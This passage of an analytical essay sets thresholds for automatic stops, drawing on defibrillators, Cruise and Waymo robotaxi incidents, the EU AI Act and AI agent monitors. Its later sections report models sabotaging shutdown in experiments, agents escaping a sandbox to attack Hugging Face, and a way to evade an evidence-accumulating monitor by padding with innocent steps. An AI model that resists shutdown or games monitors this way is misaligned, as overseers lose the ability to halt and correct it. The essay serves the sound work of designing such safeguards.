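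The inequality p > C / (B + C) strongly favours waiting here. B is the harm avoided by not dragging someone, and C is the harm done by blocking a lane for a minute. Even if the chance p that someone is under the car is only 1%, waiting is worthwhile as long as B is more than 99 times C, which it surely is. The car would also rarely have to wait. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. A rule covering every object that might be a person would apply somewhat more often.

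Koopman suspects that the car moved within a twentieth of a second because its designers wanted it to clear the road quickly, in response to public criticism of stranded robotaxis that had blocked traffic. If so, the design that reduced these common blockages also made a rare injury worse.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise updated the collision system and said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. It didn't explain in the filing how the software now chooses between staying and pulling over. Treating poor tracking as a reason to stay put would have worked in this case. Abbott's VF Therapy Assurance similarly makes a defibrillator readier to act when its signal weakens. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so the new response has no long record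 on public roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had the opposite problem two years later, when its cars stayed still for too long. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

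According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars correctly recognised the dark traffic lights and were designed to treat each intersection as a four-way stop. But a car would sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm its choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

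Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure is hard to interpret because the company didn't publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. If 70 other crossings had ended with a stranded car, the failure rate would have been about 1%, but 70 blocked streets could do a lot of harm in a city where the traffic lights are out.

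As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This second stop was better than the first because it took the cars out of traffic.

### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

A false alarm in a defibrillator affects one patient, but cars in a fleet run the same software and meet the same conditions, so their alarms can go off at the same time. A stop that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when hundreds stop at once.

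A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has N cars, each moving car asks for help r times a minute on average, and the remote staff can answer μ requests a minute. If all the cars together ask for less than μ, few of them wait long. If they ask for more, a queue forms and grows until so many cars are standing still that the remaining ones produce only μ requests a minute. At that point μ/r cars are moving, so

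number of cars waiting ≈ N − μ/r, when Nr > μ.

In an example with invented numbers, 800 cars share staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the staff get eight requests a minute. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every ten minutes, the model settles with 200 cars moving and 600 waiting an average of 30 minutes each.

| Change during the power cut | Cars waiting |
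|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Twice as many staff | 400 |
| Half as many requests per moving car | 400 |
| A quarter as many requests per moving car | Few |
| Same staff, but no car waits more than a minute | At most about 73 |

A different trigger threshold would therefore have helped, because cars that sent fewer requests would have caused a smaller queue or none. Waymo's main change works this way. It gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". A power cut across the whole district makes it more likely that a dark traffic light has simply lost power, so a car with this information has less reason to send a request. The update adds information to the car's decision, as a discriminator does in a defibrillator.

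Under the change in the last row of the table, a car that had waited a minute without an answer would either treat the intersection as a four-way stop or pull over to the kerb. Unlike the folder deletions that Claude Code blocks when nobody answers, this decision can't wait, because the car gets in the way of more people the longer it stands in the intersection.

Crossing without confirmation is also risky. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut, and a car that proceeds as if at a four-way stop could drive through an officer's signal. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in November 2026 partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The report does not link that fault to the changes made after the power cut. Waymo also promised to improve its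 emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

### Waymo's cars in a construction closure

In November 2026, Waymo cars failed to stop when they should have. Three drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

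Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), but its cars continued to drive on city streets. The company told Paoletto that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The public accounts don't explain what the cars' sensors registered at the closure. A lower threshold for turning back might have kept the cars out if the software recorded the cones and signs but gave them too little weight, though not if it failed to recognise the closure at all. Braking to a halt in a freeway lane could also cause a crash, and a car that stops inside the closure is among workers and moving equipment. When it is unclear whether a lane is open, a car would do better to slow down and leave at the next exit, which requires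 detecting the problem early.

Three cars making the same mistake is another example of errors that occur together. An alert from the first car could have kept the others away, if there was enough time between them and a person or system had recognised the first mistake.

The DMV's ban also resembles an automatic stop, except that people judge the evidence. Repeated incidents triggered it. After Waymo cars entered construction zones in May, the company accepted restrictions and made corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall for cars that had driven past ramp-closure signs. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt to freeway rides in the state was the second of the year.

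The earlier halt evidently ended before Waymo had solved the problem, much as one St. Jude defibrillator ended an episode while its patient was still in VF. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before it returns to the freeways. By 30 November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and Rivers reports that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

A halt of this kind creates risks of its own, because passengers still have to travel. Sataua reports Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the same were true on freeways, each mile that passengers switched to human drivers would carry more than five times the risk of an injury crash. But an average over so much ordinary driving is weak evidence about construction zones, where one mistake could kill several workers.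 Banning the cars only from freeways was a reasonable compromise, since it removed the known danger and left most of the service running.

### The legal duty to provide a stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

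The original text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as machinery. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Driverless cars come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

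Article 14 requires that a person have the means to intervene, which would have done little for the pedestrian under the Cruise car. It doesn't require the system to stop by itself, and it sets no trigger threshold, detection delay or acceptable error rate. The words "in a safe state" are more useful because they require the designer to work out what happens after someone presses the stop button. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but largely lets them choose those thresholds.

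## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to set an AI trigger

Every system in this table has to act on incomplete evidence and can do harm by acting or by holding back. The systems differ most in how long they can wait and in whether the danger might pass on its own.

| System | What it measures | Cost of a false trigger | Cost of a miss | Time available | Can the danger pass by itself? | Who notices a false trigger | Who notices a miss |
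|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Heart rate, duration, signal shape | Pain, fear, sometimes a new arrhythmia | Fainting or death | Seconds to minutes | Often for VT, rarely for VF | The patient, if shocked | Often nobody, unless someone reads the device |
| Claude Code auto mode | A proposed action and the user's messages | A retry or an unfinished task | Lost data or leaked passwords | As long as the check takes | Not once the action runs | The agent, and the user if it recurs | The user, perhaps much later |
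| Experimental monitors of agents and robots | Predicted failure or lack of progress | A ruined run or a reset | Wasted time | Dozens of steps | Sometimes | Researchers, by replaying the run | Researchers, when the run fails |
| Stock-market halt | Price changes | Blocked trades, perhaps a rush to sell | Trades at distorted prices | Seconds to minutes | Sometimes | Everyone sees the halt, but not whether the market needed it | Everyone sees the fall |
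| Driverless car | Faults, collisions, road conditions | A blocked road | Injury or death | Under a second to minutes | Sometimes | Other drivers and emergency crews | The people harmed |

False triggers are often easier to notice than misses. Drivers complain about a stranded car, but a dangerous command that no monitor caught may cause harm that nobody notices. A designer who mainly responds to complaints will tend to set the threshold too high. Early defibrillators had the opposite problem, because a needless shock looked like one that had saved the patient.

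### From heart patients to AI systems

None of the defibrillator trials involved an AI agent, so applying their results to one is an inference. Two medical papers have already made that inference for AI in health care. In *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems that treat arrhythmias should follow the programming trials by acting conservatively and trying the least harmful treatment first. They suggest letting a learning program propose treatments while fixed rules veto anything outside approved limits. In *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, Modi (2026) compares defibrillators with hospital AI agents in general. Modi thinks doctors came to trust defibrillators because they could adjust the detection zones, grade the treatments, override the device and inspect its records.

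AbuBaha and colleagues draw too strong a lesson about timing when they attribute the benefit in MADIT-RIT to controlling when and how treatment escalates. The high-rate group had the clearest reduction in deaths, but it hardly waited longer for treatment than the conventional group. Modi's point about records also needs a qualification, since the Barts clinic discovered its missed arrhythmias only because some devices happened to transmit data after the patients died.

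The comparison is looser for coding agents and cars. The medical results can't supply a threshold for these systems, but the structure of the decision carries over, including the trade-off between waiting for better evidence and stopping a real danger quickly.

### How long to wait

Suppose a monitor detects something suspicious. With probability p the danger is real and continues until the system acts, and each second of delay adds harm h. Otherwise the episode is harmless and fades by itself. Harmless episodes have a time constant T, so a share e^(−t/T) of them are still going after t seconds. About 37% remain after T seconds and 14% after 2T. Acting on a harmless episode does harm C.

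If the system waits t seconds before acting, then

expected loss = (1 − p)Ce^(−t/T) + pht.

The first term is the expected cost of a false action, which falls as harmless episodes end. The second is the expected harm from delay, which rises steadily. The loss is smallest when a little more waiting would add exactly as much harm as it saves:

(1 − p)(C/T)e^(−t/T) = ph.

Solving for t gives

best wait = T × ln[(1 − p)C / (phT)].

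If the result is negative, the system should act at once. The examples below use invented numbers, with p = 0.1 and C = 1 throughout.

| T (seconds) | h (per second) | Best wait | Expected loss if acting at once | Expected loss at the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 seconds | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2 | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.8 seconds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.2 | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |

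In the second row, waiting does too much harm to be worthwhile. In the last row, harmless episodes last so long that too few of them end during the wait. There, as with long-lasting atrial fibrillation, a discriminator would help more than a longer delay.

The formula is closely related to the rule p > C / (B + C). As harmless episodes end, the probability that a remaining episode is dangerous rises, and the system should act once that probability exceeds C / (hT + C). Here hT replaces B because the choice is now between acting immediately and acting a little later. In the first example, only a ninth of the harmless episodes remain after 11 seconds. Harmless and dangerous episodes are then equally common, so the probability of danger has risen from 10% to 50%.

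In the RELEVANT study, 90% of episodes ended between the short count and the long one. At 200 beats per minute, that gives a rough estimate of a little over two seconds for T in defibrillators.

Real dangers don't always fit the model. Some VT that looks dangerous ends by itself, which favours a longer wait. The harm from VF accelerates, so a few seconds of delay do much less damage at the start than several minutes later.

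The value of h may also vary greatly between cases. Because the expected loss is proportional to h, the formula should use its average over all real dangers, even if most are far milder than that average. Suppose h is 0.2 for 99 of every 100 real dangers and 200 for the other. The average is about 2.2, so the system in the first example should act at once instead of waiting 11 seconds. An engineer who tuned the delay on everyday failures would probably never see the rare danger that accounts for most of this average.

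### Measuring before acting

A defibrillator's monitor-only zone records rhythms without treating them. An AI developer can run a new monitor the same way for a few weeks, logging what it would have stopped, while separate fixed limits still block irreversible actions. The log shows how often the monitor would trigger. If people check the logged cases, the developer can also estimate p and T.

Silent recording can't show what an intervention would do. To find out, the developer can turn the monitor on in a randomly chosen share of sessions and compare them with the rest. The comparison should cover completed work, damage, delay and how often people switch the monitor off. The robot experiments showed that detection scores are a poor substitute for this comparison.

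Modi notes that many clinical AI systems go into use after tests on past data rather than randomised trials. Developers of software agents have less reason to skip randomisation when mistakes do little harm, because they can automatically assign settings to thousands of sessions. The small pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend is a sensible first step.

The comparison should include the option of never interrupting the agent. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that when interruptions ruin more runs than they rescue, letting the agent finish several attempts and then choosing the best works better. This suits a question-answering task or a code change that stays in a test environment, but not a task where every attempt sends a payment.

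### Matching the response to the danger

Like the delayed settings in MADIT-RIT, an AI trigger can grade delays by severity if the developer sorts actions by the harm they could do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three factors: the stakes, how easily someone could reverse the action, and what the agent's design enables it to do. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. These categories help identify where h is high, but they don't provide thresholds.

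A developer can also lower h directly by keeping good backups and a quick way to undo an agent's changes, which lets the monitor wait longer for better evidence. Halving h lengthens the best wait by about 0.7T, or 3.5 seconds in the first example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that whoever controls the agent's environment be able to reverse the agent's effects as well as halt it. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down.

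Two other mild options, both suggested by Chen and colleagues, are to require the agent to choose a different next action or to pass the task and its error history to a more capable model. But a mild response can still cause harm or fail to work. Pacing is gentler than a shock but can provoke new arrhythmias, and refusing a single action may do little if the agent can keep looking for another route to the same result.

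The following is one way to apply these ideas to a monitor that checks individual actions, a circuit breaker that responds to patterns, and a full shutdown.

| | Trigger | Delay | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | One risky action | Hold the action during the check | Refuse it or ask a person | The next action passes its own check |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated refusals, errors or unusual spending | Long enough for harmless bursts to end | Pause the affected agent or tool | A person has found the cause |
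| Shutdown | Evasion of controls, or failure of milder responses | Short, with a second check if time allows | Withdraw access, cancel queued work and save the records | Someone has fixed and retested the system |

Defibrillators usually check the rhythm again before delivering a shock. A second check is most useful before an action that does harm when it is unnecessary, but it also adds another chance to miss a danger. Suppose two independent checks each have a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Requiring both to agree lowers the false-positive rate to 0.25% but raises the false-negative rate to 19%. The system can limit the extra risk by pausing the agent when the first check detects a danger and shutting it down only if the second check agrees, much as some defibrillators try pacing while they charge.

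The calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns that engineers can't assume independence even when separate teams build the two components. If two AI monitors read the same text and have learned the same mistakes, their agreement adds little evidence. A second check is more useful if it draws on different information, such as the list of computing jobs, which auto mode's classifier doesn't receive.

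The stop itself needs testing too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft's fire-suppression system, whose failure becomes a new hazard. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes chemical plants where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that normal operation keeps under control, so operators have to shut equipment down in a set order. A halted AI agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions to other programs, so ending its main process may not end its activity.

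### Looking for misses

Reviewers should examine some cases where the monitor didn't trigger. Random samples will reveal common mistakes but seldom rare ones. If one in 10,000 actions that the monitor allowed was dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers should also sample high-stakes actions more heavily, trace any damage back to its source, and insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands to test the monitor. For this work, reviewers need records that the agent can't alter.

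Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical systems and agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to intervene. A stop that works early may keep an incident out of the database, so the 80% isn't a false-negative rate. Defibrillator recordings have the opposite bias, because they overrepresent survivors.

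Developers also need to retest a trigger after changes. A new model, tool or type of user could disrupt an AI monitor, much as moving a setting to another maker's defibrillator disrupted detection. Casper and colleagues point out that an agent retaining information between sessions may drift from the behaviour its developers tested, so developers should repeat tests even when nobody has changed the software. Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on the available responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judge each robot alarm against a particular list of possible interventions, and adding a recovery routine could make a previously unhelpful alarm useful.

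### Agents that adapt and people who attack

Unlike a heart, which can't learn its defibrillator's settings, an AI agent might learn a monitor's rules, and so might a person trying to misuse the agent. In the betting monitor that Chen and colleagues tested, one innocent-looking step cancels the evidence from about four suspicious ones. An agent that made every fifth step look innocent could therefore continue indefinitely without triggering the monitor. The monitor's statistical guarantees come from past runs and don't cover an agent that changes its behaviour to evade the rules.

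Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after researchers had told them to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when researchers moved that instruction to the standing instructions, which rank above the user's message. These situations were artificial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a benchmark of more realistic tasks, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, and this was among the less common problems.

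Agents may drift beyond their task through a series of individually reasonable steps more often than they deliberately evade controls. In one study that Perez describes, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they occurred. A trigger that accumulates evidence is well suited to detecting drift. Deliberate evasion also calls for controls the agent can't reach, such as a separate program that can withdraw the agent's passwords or cut its network connection.

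Silent recording is also less reliable because agents may change their behaviour once a monitor starts blocking them, as traders may near a price limit. Developers should keep measuring outcomes after they turn the monitor on, and avoid showing the agent how close it is to a limit.

Attackers can try to set off a stop as well as avoid one. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files and shut itself down on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. If a sensitive trigger leads straight to a shutdown, an attacker can easily disable the service. Shutdown commands should therefore require proof of the sender's identity, and weak evidence should lead only to limited responses. Casper and colleagues also report warnings about attacks meant to wear reviewers down with approval requests, so sending every doubtful case to a person isn't a complete solution.

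### Instant harm and harm to other people

Waiting to see whether a danger passes doesn't help if one action does all the damage. A payment or a deletion has to pass its check before it happens. While the action is on hold, h is close to zero, and the main drawback of a longer check is that the user waits longer. However, a check on single actions can miss frauds made up of many small payments. A circuit breaker that limits the total would catch some of them.

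A defibrillator patient usually bears most of the harm from both kinds of error. With AI, the person who gains from uninterrupted work may not be the one harmed by a miss. Suppose the harm a correct stop prevents is 99 times as large as the harm a false stop causes. If we count everyone affected, the system should act when p exceeds 1%. If the user bears all the harm of a false stop but only a tenth of the harm of a miss, the user's own interests justify acting only above about 9%. Leaving the setting entirely to users would therefore put other people at too much risk.

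In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face had the clearest evidence of harm but no direct means of switching the agents off. Outsiders need a quick way to report such activity to someone who can at least pause it.

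People who have access to a stop may not use it. In February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator without pressing the emergency button. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but an operator could reasonably rehearse an AI shutdown with the people who may have to order it.

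### Copies that fail together

Thousands of copies of an AI agent can encounter the same fault on the same day, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of a false stop each day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents stop on an average day, and more than 25 almost never do. If a shared fault stops all 1,000 on one day in a hundred, the false-positive rate and the daily average are the same, but the whole service goes down on those days.

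A thousand test runs of one model on similar tasks provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases, because a single blind spot could affect every run. Bloomfield and Rushby add that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

A monitor for the whole group can look for patterns that individual monitors miss. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, a pattern that would be hard to recognise from one agent's actions. When many agents set off their monitors at once, the cause could be a shared danger or a shared source of false alarms. Pausing the tool or connection they share would often be a better first response than stopping every agent, especially if others depend on their work.

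### Dangers too rare for a trial

Randomised trials can't settle the threshold for the worst dangers. Suppose a catastrophe occurs once in 100,000 runs and a monitor halves the risk. A trial would need about 65 catastrophes, spread over nearly nine million runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and no responsible developer would let such a trial continue.

The argument for triggering early in such cases is strong. If a catastrophe would be a million times as harmful as a false stop, the decision rule favours acting once the probability of catastrophe reaches about one in a million. People can usually recover from a false stop, but they may be unable to correct a catastrophic miss. Waiting helped heart patients partly because many arrhythmias end by themselves, whereas an AI system that has copied itself beyond its owner's control is unlikely to return by itself.

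A clean safety record would be only weak evidence that an AI system is safe. Perez cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system may avoid the kinds of power-seeking that people would detect. Warning incidents could then become rarer while the risk grows. In that case, a developer who kept raising the threshold because nothing had gone wrong would be reducing protection as the risk increased.

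The main objection to a sensitive trigger is that people switch it off if it interrupts them too often. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions while it is on, but users leave it on for only 60% of their work. It then catches 57% of dangerous actions overall. A less sensitive monitor that catches 80% and stays on for 90% of the work catches 72% overall. These figures are invented, but false shocks and permission prompts have both given people a reason to switch protection off.

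People can also stop responding to alarms without switching them off. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of AI for monitoring patients at home, fixed limits on vital signs marked 53.5% of readings as urgent, and only 40.8% of those alerts were correct. The published figures imply that the limits caught about 98% of the urgent readings, but that is of little use if staff don't have time to respond. The paper compares the result to the volume of data that had overwhelmed staff in earlier trials.

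A developer could prevent users from disabling the stop, and that would be justified for a few very dangerous abilities. But users might then move their work to a system with no monitor. Nobody can reliably measure a one-in-a-million probability, so applying that threshold literally to a full shutdown could stop almost everything.

Setting a separate threshold for each response avoids much of this conflict. Suppose holding one action for review does 1 unit of harm, a full shutdown does 1,000, and either would prevent a catastrophe that does a million. The hold is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above about one in a million, but the shutdown only if it is above about one in a thousand. Weak evidence can therefore justify withholding a dangerous tool even when it doesn't justify stopping the whole system.

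Developers need to build such narrow responses before an emergency. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages within three weeks, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. If this narrower block had been ready on the first day, the government might have had less reason to order a wider one.
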